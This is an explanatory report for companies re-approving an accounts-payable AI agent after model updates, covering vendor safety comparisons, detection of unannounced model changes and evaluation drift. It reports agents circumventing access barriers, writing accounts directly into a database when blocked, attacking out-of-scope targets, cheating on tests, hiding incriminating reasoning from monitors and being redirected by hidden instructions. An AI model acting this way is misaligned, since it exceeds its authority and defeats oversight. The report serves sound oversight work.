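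Not every update makes such a difference. AISI also measured how often models broke the rules of its cyber tests to solve them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A deployer looking only at these figures would have seen little reason to worry about moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

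### What the vendor tests again

Vendors test new models against old ones. The table gives some of the comparisons in OpenAI's system card for Astra. Lower scores are better in every comparison.

| What OpenAI or its partner measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions in outside content redirected the agent within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| The agent looked for a way round a barrier, such as an access-denied message | 64% | 19% |
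| Unauthorised transactions in office tasks, without a confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions in office tasks, with a confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| The agent attacked a planted, out-of-scope target during a very hard security exercise | 55.4% | 0% |

Most of this is relevant to an agent that reads invoices from strangers and pays them, and Astra does better on every line. But the last line is hard to reconcile with AISI's comparison. Both tests measure whether a model attacks something outside its task when a security exercise proves too difficult. Sol did so far more often than Astra in OpenAI's test, but less often in AISI's. The tests differ in their targets and surroundings, so both results can be correct. A deployer can't infer from either result that the new model "stays in scope" in general. OpenAI cautions that an attack rate of zero in its test doesn't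 establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

The company wants to know whether its own agent, with its own instructions, tools and suppliers, will stay within the boundary that the finance director approved. The two lines on unauthorised transactions show how much depends on that setup. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. Giving it to Sol cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, almost as large a fall as replacing Sol with Astra without the policy. A company that writes its own instructions can't know which line its agent's results will resemble until it runs its own tests. It also can't compare the 4.3% directly with its own rate of 6 in 600, because OpenAI designed its test tasks to provoke mistakes.

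An overall improvement can also hide a decline in the one behaviour that matters to a particular deployer. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It found 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, but Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one published case, a user asked Astra to add test accounts to a workspace. When the normal route was blocked, Astra used an administrative connection to write the accounts directly into the database. This is very close to the accounts-payable example, with a workspace in place of the supplier file. OpenAI describes the exercise as a signal about its internal use, not a direct measure of safety when customers use the models.

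*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra's gains are consistent with training that patches individual failures without fixing their cause. The post describes the milder flags as almost equally common in both models, but the system card gives 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, so that part of its argument is weak. Its broader concern is harder to dismiss, because the largest improvements come from narrow tests, while unauthorised transactions under the default policy fell only from 7.4% to 4.3%.

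A better-behaved model can also be harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If a deployer's approval depended on software that reads the agent's reasoning and raises an alarm, the update may have made that safeguard less reliable, even though the safeguard is needed less often.

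A system card can also change after publication. OpenAI revised this one on three dates in September 2026, correcting some health results and adding results from updated alignment tests. A deployer that cites a card in its authorisation record should note the date of the version it read.

### Pinning the old snapshot or updating

A customer can pin the agent to its approved snapshot and refuse updates for as long as possible. The test results then still apply to the agent, but the old model's weaknesses remain. In the comparison above, hidden instructions redirected Sol about three times as often as Astra. Attackers also have time to study a model that doesn't change, and they can use newer models to do it. For an agent that opens invoices from outside, staying on the old snapshot could well be riskier than updating.

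This is a good argument for changing the model quickly, but not for giving the new model more authority, because the company can replace the model and leave the limits where they are. The finance director may weigh better resistance to manipulation when someone asks for a higher limit. It would be odd to let the same evidence raise the limit without anyone asking, particularly since resistance to outsiders' instructions is weak evidence of what a model will do on its own initiative. Astra improved at resisting such instructions, but AISI still found that it attacked out-of-scope targets more often than Sol did.

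When the vendor retires the old model on 11 December, the company can't refuse the new one, but it can still decide whether the new model may make payments, so the review is more than a formality. OpenAI may offer some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but they would have to ask its sales team, and a small company can't count on getting it. If the tests aren't finished by 11 December, the new model can read invoices and prepare payments for a clerk to release. This takes staff time, so the review should begin when the notice arrives rather than when the shutdown approaches.

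The workload of repeated reviews is the most serious practical difficulty. A company that moved to each recommended replacement as soon as OpenAI named it could face several reviews a year for a single agent, and many companies run dozens of agents. Zhang and Zhang don't ask for a new user approval after every model update, but some of the reviews that the transition envelope does call for will turn up no problems.

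The company can reduce the cost by skipping intermediate models and moving to the one likely to stay available longest. It can also reuse its test tasks, so that most of the work is computing time. It can spend less on agents that only read documents, since a new model has less room to expand what they do, and it can approve some routine updates in advance. Someone still has to spend time looking at what the new model did differently, because that is where an unnoticed expansion in what the agent does would show.

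### Starting the new model under the old ceiling

There is a middle position between freezing the old model and trusting the new one. The new model starts under the old model's limit on authority, runs alongside the old model for a while, and gains authority only when someone grants it.

For the accounts-payable agent, the company could first check which commands each tool's connection accepts and block the agent's login from using the one that edits the supplier file. It would then give the old and new models the same 600 tasks, rerunning the old model because its March results may also reflect instructions or tools that have since changed. Staff would count out-of-scope actions as before and also list every kind of action that the new model took and the old one did not. An attempt to edit the supplier file would appear on that list even if the agent went on to pay the right supplier the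 right amount.

Rare behaviour may not show up in 600 tasks. A model that attempted such an edit in one of every 200 tasks, on average, would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 600 without attempting one (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the agent handles 300 invoices a day, that rate means one or two attempts a day.

Running both models in parallel on real invoices gives more evidence. The old model continues to pay the invoices. The new one receives the same invoices, but its payment requests go to a log instead of the bank. However, an agent works in several steps, and each step depends on the response to the previous one. If the new model submits a payment and gets no response, it may try something it would never do in normal operation.

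OpenAI faced this problem when it replayed its coding tasks. It kept the earlier conversation fixed, let each model produce only the last turn, and used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. To check how realistic the imitations were, it showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. A payment form is much simpler to imitate than a programmer's workspace, so a stand-in that returns the usual confirmations and error messages may be good enough.

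When the new model takes over, the company might at first limit it to 1,000 euros per payment and keep the old snapshot ready until the vendor shuts it down. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation and then restricting its use for an initial period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. Astra's hacking ability gave OpenAI a special reason for caution, so the case is a precedent for powerful models but doesn't prove that every update needs the same treatment.

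The old ceiling may also be too loose for the new model. The finance director accepted a ceiling of 5,000 euros per payment when the agent had never split an invoice. If the log shows the new model paying an 8,000-euro invoice in two halves, the director has a reason to add a limit per invoice before the switch.

The company may also want the new model to help correct outdated bank details, which would save the clerks tedious work. That would be a request for wider authority, and it would need its own limit and a test set of forged and genuine account changes. For instance, the agent might propose each change, and a clerk would telephone the supplier before entering it. If the finance director refuses the request, the new model does the same job as the old one, with the same permissions.

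## Detecting model changes that the vendor did not announce

The company can run an old and a new model side by side only if it knows a switch is coming. Vendors sometimes change the system that answers the agent's requests without telling customers, and sometimes a fault changes it before the vendor notices. The agent may then behave differently even though the authorisation record still names the right snapshot.

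### How a model can change under the same name

Apart from moving an alias, a provider can quantise the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. This reduces computing costs but changes some answers. Answers can also change because of a fault in the software that runs the model, or because of a new system prompt, the hidden instructions that a vendor puts ahead of the customer's own. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, on X.

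A provider can also serve a different model under the same name. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected the change through their own monitoring and then found it listed in Together AI's public changelog.

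Even a disclosed change is easy to miss if the model's name stays the same. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI published this in an addendum to its safety report, but both versions are called GPT-6 Luna.

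Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to the question with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task. The study compared two openly different versions, so *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) misreads it in citing another result as a drop "without any version change". That result was a fall from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly.

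Critics objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost ability. A model that wraps correct code in extra formatting fails a test that runs its output directly, although it can program as well as before. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attributed part of GPT-4's drop in accuracy on prime numbers to the model following the instruction to reason step by step less readily. The objection is fair, but it matters less to a deployer than to someone ranking models. If the agent starts writing "approximately" before the amount and the payment form rejects the entry, suppliers go unpaid whether or not the model has lost any ability.

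### Repeating a fixed set of probes

A probe is a prompt that someone sends only to see how the model responds. The accounts-payable company could store 100 old invoices, including some that the agent should pay, some it should hold and some it should refer to a clerk. Every night a script would give them to the agent with the same instructions and settings, using a stand-in for the payment form, and list the invoices that the agent handled differently from before. *ChatLog* (2023), an early project of this kind, recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals.

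*RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure of the difference between two versions of a system:

D = Pr[g(t, x) ≠ g(t+1, x)]

Here g(t, x) is the type of outcome version t produces for request x, such as paying or referring. If 4 of the 100 invoices change outcome, D is about 0.04. The company needs to know how much D varies when nothing has changed, because a model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Running the set several times on the first day gives a rough estimate of this variation.

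The measure misses changes within one type of outcome. For example, it shows no change when an agent that used to pay the right supplier starts paying the wrong one, because the agent chose "pay" both times. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring whether each answer is correct, which here means comparing the payee and the amount.

Running whole tasks is the method closest to the agent's real work, but it costs more than checking single words. Chauvin and Le Merrer mention DailyBench, a volunteer project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company whose agent pays its suppliers could afford that.

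### Comparing two samples of answers

A probe set detects changes in particular outcomes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether the whole range of a model's answers has changed, using a two-sample test. Such a test estimates how likely two sets of observations are to differ as much as they do if both have the same source. It works as follows:

1. The auditor picks a set of prompts, for instance 25 opening fragments of Wikipedia articles.
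2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference, and as many from the service under test. For a closed model, the reference can be answers that the same service gave earlier.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word).
4. It combines these counts into a distance between the two sets.
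5. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance. If few shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy. With s for the average similarity of two answers, P for the reference and Q for the service under test, it is:

MMD = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 s(P, Q)

If answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, the result is close to zero.

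In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power (the share of real changes a test catches) of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest reduction in precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one provider's service for one of four Llama models from Meta. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

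*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller models and was usually near 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. It also found that different serving software could produce large differences between the outputs of copies of the same model. A company that compares its vendor's current answers with earlier ones avoids part of this problem, but a harmless software upgrade could still set off the test.

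### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it might produce. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. These carry far more information than the chosen token, because a small change in the model may shift all of them while the same token remains the most likely.

In their 2025 method, Chauvin and colleagues send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and request one token with its log probabilities. They repeat this ten times for each period. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method averages them for each token, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two periods:

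S = (1/n) Σ |a(i, 1) − a(i, 2)|

Here n is the number of tokens observed and a(i, 1) is the average log probability of token i in the first period. Shuffling the responses between the periods shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone may download and host. Nobody knows how many were real. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details when asked about earlier cases, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The results suggest that a company is more likely to encounter unannounced changes when it rents an open model from a hosting firm than when it buys directly from a large vendor, although the monitoring period was short.

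Only 23% of the endpoints the group could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A vendor can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, though not for those made through OpenAI's own interface.

### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

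The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describes B3IT, a method that does not need the model's token probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is at its lowest, a model normally gives the same first token each time. On border inputs it gives sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can make it favour one of them.

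To find border inputs, the program sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then samples each remaining prompt 50 times as a reference. At every later check, it samples each prompt three more times and compares the first tokens with the reference.

The paper's error bounds show why the program needs several prompts. Suppose an unchanged model alternates evenly between two tokens on one prompt. Three new samples will all match with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so a rule that raised an alarm whenever a token was missing would give a false alarm in a quarter of checks. With ten samples, the false alarm rate falls to about 1 in 500. The program instead averages the differences over five prompts.

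The table compares four methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. AUC is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What it reads | AUC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 algebra questions | Whether each answer is right | 0.88 | $332 |
| Two-sample test | Answers of 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
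| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three results come from the 2025 paper and the last from the 2026 one, which used more models. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters. Largely the same researchers built the benchmark and the two cheap methods. On commercial services, they found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints, but they left out the more expensive ones. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. A company using a large reasoning model would have to find out whether the method works on that model.

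### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send only a fraction of requests to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and describes the answers as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

If a vendor sends 10% of requests to a substitute for the advertised model, a check with 15 requests has about a 21% chance of never reaching the substitute (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

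*API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents and needed a few minutes of local computing. It met its criterion for false alarms on all 26 endpoints with no substitution. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the limit of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 complete substitutions it tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. *KBF* also compares a reseller with the vendor's official service, so it is less useful when the vendor made the change.

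### Three cases from the vendors' own accounts

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

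OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, and the company released the update. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. Within five days, people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT got the new version, then the new version with different hidden instructions, then the old version again, all under the same name.

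Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that, from 5 August 2025, the company's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two further faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other made the software drop the most likely token.

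Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed the main fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began. Its tests had missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

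A customer's own test would probably have missed the problem in its first weeks too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a two-sample test with 250 requests would have included about two misrouted ones. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. An agent working through a long task could therefore have received many bad answers in a row while the customer's tests showed no problem.

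The 2026 case shows that a deployer can also monitor the wrong thing. In March and April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an AI executive at AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes:

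- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it explained in the product. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a fault that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt line limiting the length of answers. It removed the line on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

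Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated internal experiments hid the second fault, and several weeks of testing the new line had shown no decline.

The API, which customers' software uses to call the model directly, was unaffected, so a company that used Claude Code but sent its probes to the API would have found nothing. Short probes inside Claude Code would also have missed the second fault, because it appeared only after an idle hour. An accounts-payable agent that waits overnight for a supplier's reply could encounter this kind of fault, so at least one of its probes should include a long pause.

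Users noticed something in all three cases, so the company should give its clerks an easy way to report odd behaviour. But complaints alone are poor evidence that a model has changed. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports on a study of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month because people had become used to better models.

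### What to do after an alarm

All these tests detect that outputs differ, but they don't measure whether the agent has become more likely to pay a fraudster. One of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected was probably just a change in how the service turns tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Gao and colleagues' distance measure accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming tasks. A sensitive test would also flag a change that fixed a security weakness, which might make the agent safer.

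The company should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to run its own evaluation. It can first repeat the test with fresh samples, since a daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would give about 18 false alarms a year. It should also rule out a change on its own side, such as an edited instruction, and ask the vendor what happened. If the difference persists, the company should rerun the authorisation tasks even without an answer from the vendor. Staff can start with the invoices that the agent now handles differently and check whether it paid someone it shouldn't have or used a tool in a new way.

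## Deteriorating evaluations: when test results no longer support the authorisation

Suppose the company reruns its 600 test tasks in September. The agent might take 12 out-of-scope actions instead of 6. It might take 6 again, but a third of the real invoices now come from Poland and the test set contains no Polish ones. Or it might take none, but a clerk finds that the agent wrote "this looks like a test" in its reasoning on half the tasks.

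All of these are evaluation drift, a growing gap between what the test results showed when the company approved the agent and what they show, or can show, now. But they affect the approval in different ways.

| What has happened | What the company learns about the agent | Effect on the authorisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score falls on an unchanged test | It has probably become worse | There is evidence against the permission |
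| The work moves away from what the company tested | Little about how it handles the new work | The evidence supports only the old part of the work |
| The test no longer separates good agents from bad ones | Nothing, even if the score looks fine | The evidence has expired |

A company that watches only the score will notice if it falls, but can easily miss the other two changes because the score may stay the same or even improve.

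### Whether a fall in the score is real

The agent took six out-of-scope actions in 600 sampled tasks, an estimated rate of 1%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.2%, so the agent that the finance director approved may have been failing on as few as one task in 200 or as many as one in 45.

This makes the September result hard to interpret. The number of failures doubled from six to twelve, but if the true failure rate were 1.5% on both occasions, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more nearly one time in five.

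The company can work out in advance how many tasks it needs. Suppose it wants to notice a rise from 1% to 3%, with an 80% chance of catching the rise if it happens and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of tasks for each version is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 770

The factor 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. With only 600 tasks per version, the company would miss a tripling of the failure rate about three times in ten. It would need about 2,300 tasks per version to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

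A test with no failures is also weak evidence. An agent that passes all 300 tasks could still have a failure rate near 1%, the rate the company started with, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

These calculations assume that tasks fail independently of each other, but they often don't. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran an unchanged financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. The agent met between 105 and 123 of the 149 grading criteria, a spread of twelve percentage points. Criteria for the same question tend to fail together. On one question, a slightly wrong starting figure was enough to make the agent fail all eight criteria.

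The study also shows how a company can mistake this noise for progress. Galeone and colleagues used an optimisation program that by default accepted any change that raised the pass rate by one point in a single run. One series of accepted changes gained 14 points on the practice questions but only 1.5 on questions the program had not seen, and the smaller gain was indistinguishable from zero. A company that reopened an approval after every one-point fall would also mistake noise for deterioration. The study tested one agent on few questions, so the spread it found won't carry over to invoices. The company has to measure its own spread with repeat runs, as it would for its nightly probes.

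Evaluation scores sometimes change because the scorer has changed, not the agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an agent that conducts live job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews. A second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. That difference was larger than the agent's measured improvement over the whole period, 0.53 standard deviations, and the average score hid most of the improvement because the stricter reviewer joined while the agent was improving. The second reviewer was also more lenient than the first when flagging critical failures, so the firm could not have corrected the scores by adding a constant to one reviewer's.

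Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer across all batches. They count a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer. If the company uses a model to decide which of the agent's actions were out of scope, and the vendor updates that model between March and September, the two months' scores aren't comparable until the updated model has rescored some of the March records.

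Repeating the failed tasks takes little effort and helps tell a real weakness from bad luck. In the benchmark *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which measures whether agents stay within their permissions over several steps, tasks that went wrong at least once in four runs went wrong in 83–86% of runs on average. If the accounts-payable agent pays the wrong supplier in eight out of ten runs of the same invoice, chance is not a plausible explanation, whatever the overall score.

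Once the company has established that a fall in test results is real, it needs to find out what failed. Galeone and colleagues traced 20 failed runs to the part of the system whose owner could fix it: 13 to the agent's instructions, 3 to its tools and 4 to the model. A failure caused by poor instructions counts against the agent as much as one caused by the model, because the instructions are part of what the company authorised. But poor instructions may take only an afternoon to fix, whereas the company may have to wait for the vendor to fix a weakness in the model.

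### A running count between tests

Regularly repeating the 600 tasks produces false alarms, just as daily checks for a changed model do. The company has a similar problem if it looks at the results every day and stops as soon as they seem bad, because each look is another chance for a false alarm.

A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by keeping a single running total designed for continuous use. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a testing tool for agents, agentrial, that includes one. For the accounts-payable agent, the total S starts at zero and changes after each task:

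S(new) = max(0, S(old) + w)

The weight w compares how likely the outcome is at a failure rate of 3% and at 1%:

- After a failure, w = ln(0.03/0.01) ≈ 1.10.
- After a success, w = ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ −0.0204.

So each failure adds 1.10, each success subtracts about 0.020, and the total never goes below zero. If the agent fails once, completes 20 tasks correctly and fails again, the total rises to 1.10, falls to about 0.70 and then rises to about 1.80. Roughly 55 successes in a row cancel one failure. The company starts a review when the total reaches 6.9.

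If the failure rate rises to 3%, the total climbs by an average of 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.013 per task, so it takes roughly 525 tasks to reach 6.9. The alarm therefore comes after about three days at 200 tasks a day, but after about a year at ten tasks a week.

A lower alarm level detects a real problem sooner but produces more false alarms. At a level of 6.9 and a true rate of 1%, false alarms are on average more than 100,000 tasks apart, or well over a year at 200 tasks a day. Lowering the level to 4.6 would shorten the wait for a real alarm to about 350 tasks, but false alarms would come every two or three months.

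A wrong assumption about the starting failure rate is a less obvious source of false alarms. The company set the weights for an agent that fails on 1% of tasks, but the March results are also compatible with 2%. If the true rate was 2% all along, the alarm will probably go off within a week or two even though nothing has changed. The director would still learn from it that the agent was never as good as the approval assumed, but staff would waste time if they looked only for a recent cause.

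The count also depends on somebody finding the failures. The payment system can log the attempts it rejects, but a payment to the wrong supplier looks like any other until a clerk checks it. If clerks check one payment in ten, 200 payments a day yield only 20 results, and the same alarm takes 26 days to go off. Meanwhile, the agent keeps making the unchecked payments, which fail at the same rate.

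Even if every task is checked, an agent that fails on 3% of tasks will have taken about 16 out-of-scope actions by its 525th task. That may be acceptable for emails drafted to the wrong person, but not for payments to a fraudster, so a single serious failure should lead to a review whatever the total. This rule matters most for an agent with ten tasks a week, because its live results accumulate too slowly to show a moderate decline in good time. The company therefore has to run a large batch of test tasks after events such as a new model, a near miss or a new type of invoice. That batch can be as large as the computing budget allows, however few invoices arrive.

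*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) shows how to estimate a production agent's full score from part of its tests, which could reduce the cost of testing. However, the study did not directly measure whether the method detects a decline at the point where a company would block a release.

A CUSUM can also run inside a single task, on signals such as the model's uncertainty about each word. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested alarms of this kind on 2,823 runs, mostly with small models. They were weakest at detecting corrupted content, and adding a check for it raised detection only from 0.28 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. The company's main danger, a forged account number on an otherwise normal invoice, is corrupted content, so the company couldn't rely on such an alarm to catch it.

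### When the work moves away from the test

The March results still support the permission for English and German invoices, so the company can keep that part and send Polish invoices to a clerk until it has tested the agent on those too. The test will need more than a handful of invoices, because even if the agent handles 30 Polish invoices without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

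This kind of drift is easy to overlook because nobody decides on it. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the share of software and engineering jobs among the interviews rose from 17% to 27% between March and May. The share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. The recordings that reviewers scored did not identify the job or the candidate, so Zhang and Esposito could not tell how much these shifts had affected the scores. A company can avoid this problem by storing the language, supplier type and amount with each result.

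The interviewing agent also changed at times when the firm had recorded no changes to it. Its largest shift came in late May, seven weeks after the last update to the live system. The cause could have been a change that engineers had not logged, an unannounced update by the vendor or a different mix of candidates. Zhang and Esposito use the size of such unexplained shifts to estimate how long a test result stays informative. They estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred.

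That estimate is one of the few based on a deployed agent, but it is very uncertain, as the data are consistent with anything from 1 to 21 weeks. The agent also changed in a few jumps, so evidence did not lose its value at a steady rate. A company with fixed snapshots and a stable set of suppliers would probably get a longer period, and should calculate its own figure rather than copy this one.

Some larger claims about drift have weaker evidence. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success for groups of agents over long periods, but the figure comes from a simulation. The simulation shows how decline could build up and gives no basis for setting a review date.

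An agent's memory can also make it differ from the version that was tested. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make some agents less safe, and they call for repeated evaluation as an agent accumulates experience. If the company tests a fresh copy of its agent every quarter while the working agent has collected six months of supplier notes, the tested agent is different from the one in use. The test copy should start with the working agent's current memory.

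### When a good score no longer means much

A test can lose its value without any change in the agent or its work. If every candidate model completes all 600 tasks, the test is saturated and can't help the company choose between them. If the tasks have leaked into a model's training data, a good score may reflect memorisation. The scoring may also be faulty, or the agent may have found a way to pass without doing the work.

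Several of these problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers widely used to compare models. In each task, a model must fix a reported fault in real open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, such as tests that required a function name the task description never mentioned.

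That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so under that limit even a much better programmer could beat it by only about three percentage points.

The audit also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, which it apparently knew from the software's release notes. Because the solutions were correct, the score did not show whether the model had reached them through memory or skill.

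OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A model that passes 80.3% fails only 19.7%, so it must have passed many broken tasks. This is possible because, although some tests rejected correct solutions, others checked so little that incomplete ones could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

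The scale of these audits is discouraging for a small company, but the company has only 600 tasks, so reading every failure and a sample of the passes would take a few days. Its tasks are also less likely to leak because it doesn't publish them, although it should check whether its contract lets the vendor train on them.

Scoring rules can matter even more than faulty tasks when a model takes shortcuts. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

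| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the lowest figure. By the highest, Sol could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust.

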